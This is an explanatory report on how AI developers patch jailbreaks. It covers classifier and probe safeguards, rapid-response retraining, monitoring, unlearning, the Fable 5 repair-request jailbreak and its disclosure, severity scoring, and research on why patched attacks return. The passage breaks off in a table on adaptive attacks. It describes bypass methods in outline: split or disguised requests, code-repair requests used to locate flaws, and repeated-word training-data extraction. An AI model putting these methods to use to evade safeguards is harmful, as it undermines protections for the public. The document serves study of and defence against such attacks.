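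Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a February post, explains how the company trained the first version of its classifiers. Staff wrote a "constitution" listing the kinds of content to allow and to block. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. With Claude's help, they generated many example prompts and replies for each category, translated some into other languages and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. They then trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check replies, adding a fixed set of harmless questions to limit false positives. The research paper, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), notes that developers can update the rules as threats change. If a new trick appears, they can generate examples of it and retrain only the classifiers.

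Anthropic tested this version with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, some designed to get past classifiers. The attack success rate was 86% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% with the classifiers. The training data was also synthetic, so attacks invented by people could succeed more often. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase that could be due to chance. An earlier prototype went through more than 3,000 hours of attacks without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

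The first version's main weakness was that each classifier saw only one side of the conversation. Attackers could break a request into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question. These attacks also made the model less accurate. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of advanced science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

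Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the prompt classifier with one that reads the reply together with the prompt, which made disguised answers easier to spot but increased the computing needed by half. To reduce it, they split the work into two stages, in which a lightweight check screens everything and a better classifier examines only what looks suspicious. A false alarm in the first stage then uses some extra computing but doesn't block anyone.

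In the final version, the first stage is a probe, which reads the activations that the model computes anyway. If the activations for a token are a(1) to a(d), the probe's score is

w(1)a(1) + w(2)a(2) + … + w(d)a(d) + b,

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. Averaging the scores over neighbouring tokens keeps a single odd word from raising the alarm. The calculation is extremely cheap. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running even a small separate model.

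The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is then

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, because the probe's and classifier's mistakes were more independent. This fits the earlier finding that a model may represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. A probe could use that representation even when the model fails to refuse.

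The table compares four designs. An attack counts as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | High-risk attacks found | Attack attempts | Real traffic flagged | Computing, relative to the first row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
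| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Anthropic says the final version adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original. The 3.5% in the table is a share of the computing used by the older classifiers, so it is consistent with the 1% figure.

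The false positive rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% of traffic to 0.05%, when the new design is compared with the version of the old one that Cunningham and colleagues measured themselves. Anthropic reports an 87% drop because it compares the new rate with the 0.38% from 2025. Both intermediate designs flagged less traffic than the final one. These percentages count all flagged traffic, so they may include some harmful requests.

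The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. However, if it were no better than the old design, equally skilled attackers would still find at most one high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts about 15% of the time. In the other two-stage design's bounty programme, nobody found a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. Experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. UK AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking also beat classifiers that people had found hard to break.

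### Learning from one observed attack

A developer can also accept that some attacks will get through and try to block each new kind quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a safeguard can learn from a single example. For each of six attack strategies, they took one successful prompt and had a language model write about 1,000 imitations aimed at different harmful requests. They used the imitations, along with harmless prompts, to retrain a classifier that checks incoming requests.

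At Ashby, this would mean turning one logged couplet into 1,000 Latin couplets about different novels. The classifier should then recognise couplets it has never seen. It is less certain to recognise a related trick, such as a question in Greek verse, so Peng and colleagues tested both situations. The attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new prompts that used the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 on altered versions of the strategies. These are averages over GPT-4o and two small open models, all now old.

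Four simpler methods did less well. In one, a language model wrote text filters to match the observed attacks. These filters cut the success of the original strategies at least 15-fold but were much worse at catching altered versions. For the retrained classifier, the number of imitations mattered more than the ability of the model that wrote them. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, though this may understate the increase because the harmless prompts used for training and testing came from the same collection.

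The study measured how many examples a classifier needs, not how long a company would take to deploy it. Peng and colleagues also assumed that someone recognises each successful jailbreak afterwards, but a latent vulnerability that nobody notices gives the classifier no example to learn from.

### Watching accounts and traffic

Monitoring can supply those examples. A check that runs after the reply can be slower and more thorough than one that runs while the user waits, and it can use everything an account has sent. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it could watch for users who repeatedly set off its classifiers, investigate them and update the classifiers if those users had found a weakness. OpenAI also combines automatic and human review to enforce its rules, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*.

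Counting flags by account makes a weak signal stronger. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests at random. A user who sends 1,000 harmless requests has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of collecting five or more flags. An attacker whose attempts set off the classifier half the time collects five flags in about ten tries. Among a million such harmless users, a five-flag threshold would still pick out about 170. The real number would probably be higher because false positives cluster in certain accounts, such as that of a toxicology teacher who might set off the classifier every week.

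Monitoring works best against attacks that need many attempts. An attacker at Brook has to ask thousands of times, and the search for a new jailbreak often leaves a similar record of repeated attempts, as it did with Boundary Point Jailbreaking. But a reader at Ashby who learned the couplet trick elsewhere needs only one question, and if the classifier doesn't recognise Latin verse, it won't flag that question. Attackers can also spread their attempts over many accounts, so monitoring has to connect accounts that behave alike.

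A company that monitors use can suspend an account within minutes, without changing the model or its classifiers. Monitoring takes staff time, reduces users' privacy and occasionally leads to wrongful suspensions. The evidence for monitoring is weaker than for the other patches. In its 2025 post, Anthropic describes monitoring as something it could do, and it deliberately left the classifiers unchanged in the public test reported there. A company also cannot monitor people who run an open model on their own computers.

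### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Retraining, classifiers and monitoring all leave the model's dangerous knowledge in place. If a model never learned something, a jailbreak can't simply bring it out, even when the attacker has found a trigger nobody else knows.

Leaving material out of the training data should work best for knowledge that is specific and hard to work out, such as the ending of a particular novel. Leaving out material about cyberattacks would probably achieve less, because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which developers want their models to keep.

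Leaving material out of the training data also removes knowledge that defenders could use. It is slow, because a developer can't take text out of a model that has already learned from it. But it is one of the few patches that still apply when a company publishes a model's weights. Anyone with the weights can run the model without classifiers or monitoring, and can cheaply remove its refusals, as Arditi and colleagues did.

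Developers can also try to erase knowledge after training, a method called unlearning. Li and colleagues had human red-teamers spend 240 hours trying to get answers to 43 questions from a model that had undergone unlearning for hazardous biology. The red-teamers recovered some answers, so at least some of the knowledge was still in the model. Their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. Unlearning did make the attack harder, since the red-teamers succeeded less often than against any of the defences in the other tests, despite having more time. They had no technical experience in biosecurity, which Li and colleagues suspect attackers may need to recover such specialised knowledge.

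## What happened when the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak was reported?

In June 2026 Anthropic had to retrain a classifier that protected Claude Fable 5 while the model was offline worldwide. Fable 5 runs on the same neural network as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers meant to block dangerous uses of its cybersecurity abilities.

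| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon tells US officials that its researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The US government puts export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspends them for all users |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
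| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the US or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the day from unnamed sources. Officials spent hours that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

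### What the technique unblocked

Most public information about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review the report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs.

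Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to locate flaws. In one case, Fable 5 also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic mentioned this on 30 June, but in its statement on the night of the shutdown it had said only that Fable 5 identified a few minor, previously known flaws.

The trigger condition was common, since programmers often ask for repairs. Government, UK AISI and private testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Officials learned of this narrow one within about two days of release.

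Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

This is good evidence that the reported outputs gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique itself, because a test that every model passes can't show what the strongest one could do. To find out whether the technique gave access to abilities that only Mythos-class models have, someone would need to try it on code with flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities but doesn't describe a test of that kind.

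### Harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose

Anthropic sorts requests about cybersecurity into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
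| Benign | Debugging, repairing simple or known flaws | Allow, apart from some false positives |

Anthropic calls the blocked requests in the last two rows the safety margin. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score out of 100. Building a chain of exploits scores 90, finding a very difficult flaw 70, finding a routine flaw 40 and debugging 10. Blocking everything above 60 would stop the two dangerous requests. Blocking everything above 30 would also stop the search for routine flaws, which would annoy honest users but would still catch a dangerous request that the classifier scored somewhat too low.

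If an unusual wording lowers every score by 15, a limit of 30 lets the search for routine flaws through at 25 but still blocks the difficult flaw at 55. Such a jailbreak unblocks only requests within the margin. With the limit at 60, the same wording would have unblocked the difficult flaw. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger margin than any earlier model, and it argues that all the jailbreaks reported by the end of June were minor ones of this sort.

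The exploit demonstration fits that description less well, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk. However, Anthropic also says that a minor jailbreak may sometimes reach ambiguous behaviour as well as the margin. In this case, much weaker models could write the same code.

A margin also helps only if the jailbreak lowers the scores slightly. An attack designed to defeat the classifier, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, might lower the most dangerous request's score from 90 to 5, which is too large a drop for any tolerable margin to cover.

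### What "over 99%" means

Anthropic regarded the unblocked behaviour as routine defensive work, but still worked with the government to train a classifier that targets it. The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the model may still give some information in a very small fraction of cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user is notified and the request goes to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same flaws, so a user who wanted only those flaws might still get them. The patch is more useful for restricting access to Fable 5 capabilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.

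Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the figure rests on or how much their wording varied. By the 3/m rule, Anthropic would need about 300 attempts without a miss to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting past the classifier, an attacker would need about 69 tries for an even chance of success. Those tries would leave a conspicuous record, and Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so it can investigate jailbreaks.

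The figure also covers only the reported technique. In the rapid-response experiments by Peng and colleagues, retraining a classifier worked much less well on altered versions of an attack. At the rates they measured, an attack that had always worked would still succeed about 0.4% of the time in its original form and 7% of the time in an altered one. Those experiments used older models, so the numbers are only an illustration. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published four weeks after Fable 5 returned, reported a clean result for the model, but FAR.AI's tests didn't count narrow jailbreaks, so the result doesn't show whether altered versions of the technique still worked.

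Variants of this jailbreak are especially hard to block because they include all the ordinary ways of asking for code to be fixed. A classifier that catches more of them will also block more programmers, who are nearly all of the people sending such requests. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how much more often.

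Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The phrase comes from a post by Anthropic, which says the researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agree with that description, but doesn't give their results.

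Moussouris had written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would weaken the model for defenders. The first claim looks too strong, at least for the exact technique in the report. The second was right, although nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much weaker the model became for defenders.

### The case for and against the shutdown

Officials were worried about Mythos, the model underneath Fable 5. According to Kahn, it was the first model to complete both of UK AISI's simulated environments for testing hacking ability. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar set by Mythos. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or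 paused access.

There is a reasonable case for the officials' response. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using it for Mythos-level hacking, and outsiders had got past some of them with an ordinary request. Officials could not know that night how much further the technique might reach. At least five companies besides Amazon also called them that evening or the next morning.

The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic replied that a narrow jailbreak is no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. The company supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process based on technical facts. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that nobody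 had objected.

Moussouris objects mainly because defenders need AI to repair a flaw, explain why the repair matters and write tests that confirm it works. She adds that US controls can't restrict foreign models or ones that anybody can download, many of which she expected to match Fable 5 within months. As a precedent, she cites the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, which in 2013 covered "intrusion software" in language so broad that it also applied to vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Moussouris was part of the US expert group that spent years renegotiating it. Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer, but she told The Atlantic, in a passage Willison (2026) quotes, that the company wasn't paying her.

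Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls, which about 100 security professionals signed. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. The letter is therefore evidence of how much defenders valued the models, but not independent evidence about the jailbreak.

On the published evidence, Anthropic was right about the outputs in the report. It could still be reasonable to want a pause while someone checked what else the technique could do, but the order covered more than that check required. Glasswing partners already had Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to restrict their access.

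### The jailbreak that Anthropic disputed

A separate claim appeared shortly after the launch. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, posted screenshots of Fable 5 apparently giving useful information on hacking, chemistry and explosives. Pliny said the method used several AI agents to write the prompts.

Anthropic responded that some of the outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said that the method only bypassed the model's own refusals, and that the separate classifiers still worked. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got dangerous material past the classifiers.

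The disagreement is partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic's spokesperson used the word only for something that defeats the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with high-risk activities. Three weeks later, a company post defined jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and Anthropic counts safety training as a safeguard. By that definition, getting past Fable 5's refusals would be a jailbreak even if the result were harmless. The evidence is also limited, because screenshots can't establish which model wrote a reply, and Anthropic's review could find only misuse that the company knew how to recognise.

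### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

A shared scale for jailbreak severity might have shortened both arguments. Companies already use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that because jailbreaks will never be fully solved, organisations need a standard measure of severity to decide which to deal with first.

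Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale when Fable 5 returned, and Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, covered it on 3 July. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the partners working on it. The scale has four axes:

| Axis | Question | What scores high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Output that significantly speeds up experts |
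| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks does it work on? | One technique that works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | A technique that is already public |

The sum of the four scores determines a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if a single output is dangerous enough by itself, if no quick fix exists, or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another open finding.

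Capability gain counts for more than the other axes, because a technique that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the technique would score zero on capability gain, and its ease of use and publicity would not affect the rating.

The comparison with existing tools also means a rating can change while the jailbreak stays the same. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell then, assuming no other tool could, would have had a high capability gain. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same output scores zero. The floor doesn't prevent this because it limits reviewers only within a single assessment, and the later rating comes from a new one.

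Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools makes sense for deciding which one to fix first, but it can hide a weakness that several models share. Suppose five companies release equally capable models in the same month, all with the same weakness. Each could score its own jailbreak zero because the other four models offer attackers the same ability, even though nobody had that ability a month earlier.

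The most recent proposal came from the Frontier Model Forum in November. Ferreira describes it as a CVSS-style rating. Its three criteria roughly match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft.

### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

A jailbreak can unblock a strong model and still make its answers worse, which would lower the capability gain. Researchers call the loss the jailbreak tax:

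(normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues measured this tax on five sets of questions in their May 2026 study of jailbroken Claude models. They combined each jailbreak with ten ways of asking for the answer, such as requesting step-by-step reasoning, and kept the best score, as a persistent attacker would. Accuracy fell by an average of 20.4 percentage points for Haiku 4.5 and 7.1 for Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort. These drops are the 33.1% and 7.7% of normal accuracy given earlier.

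Under the average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 still beat an unimpeded Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests and came within a few points of an unimpeded Opus 4.5 on four of them. The average jailbreak therefore reduced the model's capability by roughly one generation. How much capability an attacker gains depends on whether the previous generation would have helped anyway.

Averages hide large differences between jailbreaks. For each jailbreak, the table compares the loss in accuracy with how often the jailbreak got harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifier, on three protected models.

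| Jailbreak | Exchanges the classifier missed | Accuracy lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 92–100% | Under 5% |
| Best prompt-injection method, on two of the three models | 84% | 10–14% |
| Some complex ciphers | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most of the others | Close to 0% | Varied |

Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2% at maximum effort. Versions of the attack that worked better against the classifier didn't reduce accuracy any further. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the added text affects the classifier but leaves the question intact, so the model can ignore the text and answer normally.

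They conclude that developers' safety arguments shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable. Reviewers therefore can't apply a standard discount on the capability axis. The loss of capability tends to grow with the amount of text a jailbreak adds, so a plain request for a repair should cause almost none. Anthropic's case for a low rating has to rest on how easy the flaws were to find, not on any damage to Fable 5's abilities.

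The study tests a cybersecurity scale indirectly, because most of its questions were about biology. In a preliminary experiment on a task with many steps, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 that does not refuse requests by an average of 40%. Serious cyberattacks also take many steps, so the performance loss on them could be closer to 40% than to 7.7%.

### Where to report a jailbreak

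Kahn writes that it is unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic about the problem. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and could presumably reach the right people, but most researchers can't. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

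OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics through bounty programmes. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement, they may not discuss even resolved jailbreaks elsewhere without the company's consent. It isn't clear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

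After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic opened a different channel for cyber jailbreaks on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Submissions are unpaid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risks. Another possible reason is that a leaked method for making weapons can do lasting harm, while the owners of vulnerable software can repair it.

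Developers also grade the reports they receive, and they have a reason to rate them low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale but want companies to publish their criteria and let independent experts hear appeals. They also propose a longer-term solution, a clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Researchers could publish after companies had a limited time to fix the problem. The proposal is based on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws this way since 1988. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in the outcome.

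In the Fable 5 case, a clearinghouse could have given Anthropic and the White House the same report and an outside severity rating on the same day, but it couldn't have made the government wait for a fix. Anthropic has since promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to let them test the new safeguards, while a team monitors its main reporting channels around the clock.

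## Why do patched behaviours return or survive?

Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 catches one reported technique almost every time, but the underlying model is as good at finding software flaws as before. Security engineers call a particular attack an exploit and the flaw it uses a vulnerability. Blocking an exploit is usually much quicker than removing the vulnerability, but other exploits may still use the same flaw. At Ashby, the Latin couplet is the exploit, and the vulnerability is that the chatbot can reveal the endings and refuses only the kinds of question its training covered.

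### The repeated word

The best-documented example, which no longer works, is a prompt that asked ChatGPT to keep repeating one word. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reported that the model eventually drifted into unrelated text, some of which matched its training data word for word. For about $200 in queries, the researchers collected more than 10,000 different memorised passages, including people's contact details. OpenAI has said that it trained GPT-4 to refuse requests for training data, so the prompt was a jailbreak if ChatGPT had similar training.

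It was certainly a latent vulnerability, and the standard test for memorised text missed it almost entirely. Nasr and colleagues took 1,000 of the longest passages they had extracted and asked ChatGPT to continue each one from its beginning. It reproduced the next 50 tokens for only 3.5% of them, although it had already produced all of them in response to the other prompt. A related model with less chat training reproduced 75%. Chat training had made the memorised text hard to extract with the standard test but had left it in the weights.

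The researchers reported the attack to OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published 90 days later. ChatGPT refused the prompt when 404 Media then tried it. When a reporter at The Decoder tried it, GPT-4 blocked the prompt, and GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's service repeated the word without leaking anything. But a copy of GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's cloud still drifted into random text, so a fix on one service evidently doesn't reach every copy of a model. The reporter couldn't trace that text to the training data.

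*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a post for general readers, explains that a developer can block this exploit by training the model to refuse requests for endless repetition or by filtering out such prompts. Either fix would leave two vulnerabilities in place, because the model has still memorised some of its training text and certain inputs can still make it stop behaving like a chat assistant.

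The drift outlived the original prompt, though in another company's model. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) revived it on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with a method for getting past prompt filters. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini kept repeating the word, which suggests that OpenAI's patch may have held. The study didn't try to extract training data. It cites earlier tests on Gemini 1.5 Pro in which 44% of 3,750 replies drifted, but only 0.35% of the tokens after that point were verbatim training data. Attackers therefore probably had much less to gain from exploiting the drift there.

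### Training on a few kinds of example

Unlike a filter, retraining changes the model itself, but it can still end up blocking only the exploits in the training set. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* gives an example. The attack breaks off a harmful request partway and adds a cue that invites the model to continue. The researchers sorted the cues into nine categories, such as those that announce a method, introduce an example or begin a numbered procedure.

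Researchers tried to patch a jailbreak that uses broken-off requests by training Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 such requests, each followed by a refusal. The requests covered three types of cue: a bare comma, a phrase that introduces an example and a phrase that announces a method. Although the training included all three, the model's resistance clearly improved only for the method cue. The researchers suggest that the model learned to treat this distinctive phrase as a warning sign. A phrase that introduces an example appears in too much harmless text to be a useful signal.

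The patch did worse on categories left out of its training. Numbered procedures improved, but the paper reports that most of the other omitted categories became more vulnerable and that refusals came later in the reply. Most of these changes were marginal, according to a caption in the paper, so the damage was probably small. The evidence that the patch failed to generalise is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. The training helped more with complete requests than with the broken-off ones it was meant to fix.

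The same patch increased harmful output from Qwen3-4B. That model normally handles a dangerous request by reinterpreting it as something safe, and the researchers think forcing it to refuse bluntly interfered with this behaviour.

The scoring makes small changes hard to interpret. An AI judge rated each reply from 0 to 1, and any score above 0 counted as a successful attack. But the judge's instructions reserve scores up to 0.2 for replies with no harmful content, so some of the successes were harmless by the judge's standard. The researchers checked stricter cut-offs for their main finding, that broken-off requests work better than complete ones. Raising the cut-off to 0.5 lowered the success rate from 38.4% to 25.0% for broken-off requests and from 26.4% to 13.8% for complete ones. That check doesn't cover the changes after retraining.

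### Repairing the experts

By contrast, another study seems to show that a patch can generalise well if its training data contains several kinds of attack. The study concerns mixture-of-experts models, which divide many of their layers into small networks called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token. OLMoE, for example, uses eight of the 64 experts in each layer.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* that ordinary safety training can teach the router to send jailbreaks to experts that already refuse, while the experts that produced the harmful answers change too little. The researchers gave OLMoE this training, then forced it to use its original routing while it read each jailbreak. The share of harmless replies fell from at least 99% to between 54% and 61%, depending on the attack. Before the training, it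 was 10% to 47%, so the training had fixed part of the problem, but much of the apparent improvement came from the changed routing.

Their own method, RASA, first looks for the experts most involved in successful jailbreaks. For each expert, it calculates

P(active | jailbreak that works) − P(active | same request in plain form, refused).

It then trains only the experts with the largest differences, about 10% to 15% of each layer, and keeps the router fixed. Separately, it adjusts the router so that jailbreaks follow similar routes to plain requests. When the original routing was restored, 94% to 96% of replies were still harmless. Undoing the repair in the selected experts cut the share of harmless replies from 100% to 31%, while undoing it in the same number of random experts cut it only to 92%. This is good evidence that the method changed the parts responsible for the failure.

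The table shows the percentage of OLMoE's replies that an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, considered harmless under three kinds of attack.

| RASA training | Altered characters | Nested stories | Persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47% | 10% | 24% |
| Altered characters only | 100% | 18% | 20% |
| Nested stories only | 38% | 100% | 16% |
| Persuasion only | 39% | 58% | 100% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 98% |

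The mixed training in the last row included all three of the attacks in the test, so only the harmful requests were new. On a second collection of requests, again with the same three attacks, the mixed training still gave 87% to 99%. These results show that the patch carries over to new requests, which is useful, but they don't test whether it carries over to new kinds of attack.

The rows for single attacks do test that. In Liang and colleagues' main results for OLMoE and a larger Qwen model, 6 of the 12 comparisons on attacks outside the training data improved and 6 got worse, although they write that they saw consistent improvements on such attacks. Two of the improvements were as large as 46 and 48 percentage points, so some attacks probably do share a weakness. On the second collection, 5 of OLMoE's 6 comparisons improved.

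The two studies therefore agree more than they seem to, since both patches worked best on the kinds of attack in their training data and gave uneven protection against others. When the researchers attacked OLMoE with suffixes computed specifically to avoid the repaired experts, the attack succeeded 12% of the time after RASA, compared with 60% after ordinary safety training and 85% with no extra training. An attack that used several AI agents and adapted over a conversation was harder to stop. Even after the researchers extended RASA to conversations, only 45% to 55% of the replies were harmless.

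The repair also made the models less helpful. After mixed training, the refusal rate for harmless questions that merely sound sensitive rose from 17% to 24% on OLMoE and from 5% to 24% on Qwen. After ordinary safety training, it was 50% to 97%.

### Old jailbreaks in new models

A patch can also be lost between one model and the next. In May 2026 FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, report that the model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. But a jailbreak posted on social media for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on all of the requests and took about 15 minutes to use. Two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes, each worked 99.6% of the time.

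Struppek and colleagues conclude that the old vulnerability remains "completely unpatched". Their test can't show whether DeepSeek lost a patch or never made one, and the second seems at least as likely. Fortune (2025) reported that an earlier DeepSeek model, R1, had already done poorly, failing on all 50 common jailbreak prompts that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried.

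A developer could lose a real patch when it replaces the model. Retraining changes one model's weights, and a successor built from a new pretrained model starts without those changes. The developer has to include the old attacks in the new safety training and check that the training worked. A separate classifier carries over more easily because it takes only text as input. A probe uses the model's activations, so it needs retraining because the new network represents things differently.

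Software companies guard against this with regression tests, which rerun every old failure before each release. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-6 Astra when it retried jailbreaks from earlier rounds. The DeepSeek result suggests that this check would have been worth the little effort it takes, since a single public prompt exposed the problem. However, a regression test catches only known exploits, and a model can pass by learning to recognise those exact prompts.

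Developers also can't patch copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. DeepSeek can patch the version on its own servers, but a jailbreak that works on a downloaded copy keeps working for as long as anyone runs that copy.

### Attackers who adapt

So far the attacks have mostly stayed the same while the model changed. A real attacker can also study a new defence and look for a way around it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences this way. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

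In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes inputs, scores how well each one works, and uses the best to write the next batch. The table compares a fixed attack with this kind of search on seven of the defences, using prompt injection tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model. The search could use up to 800 queries per test case.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adapted attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
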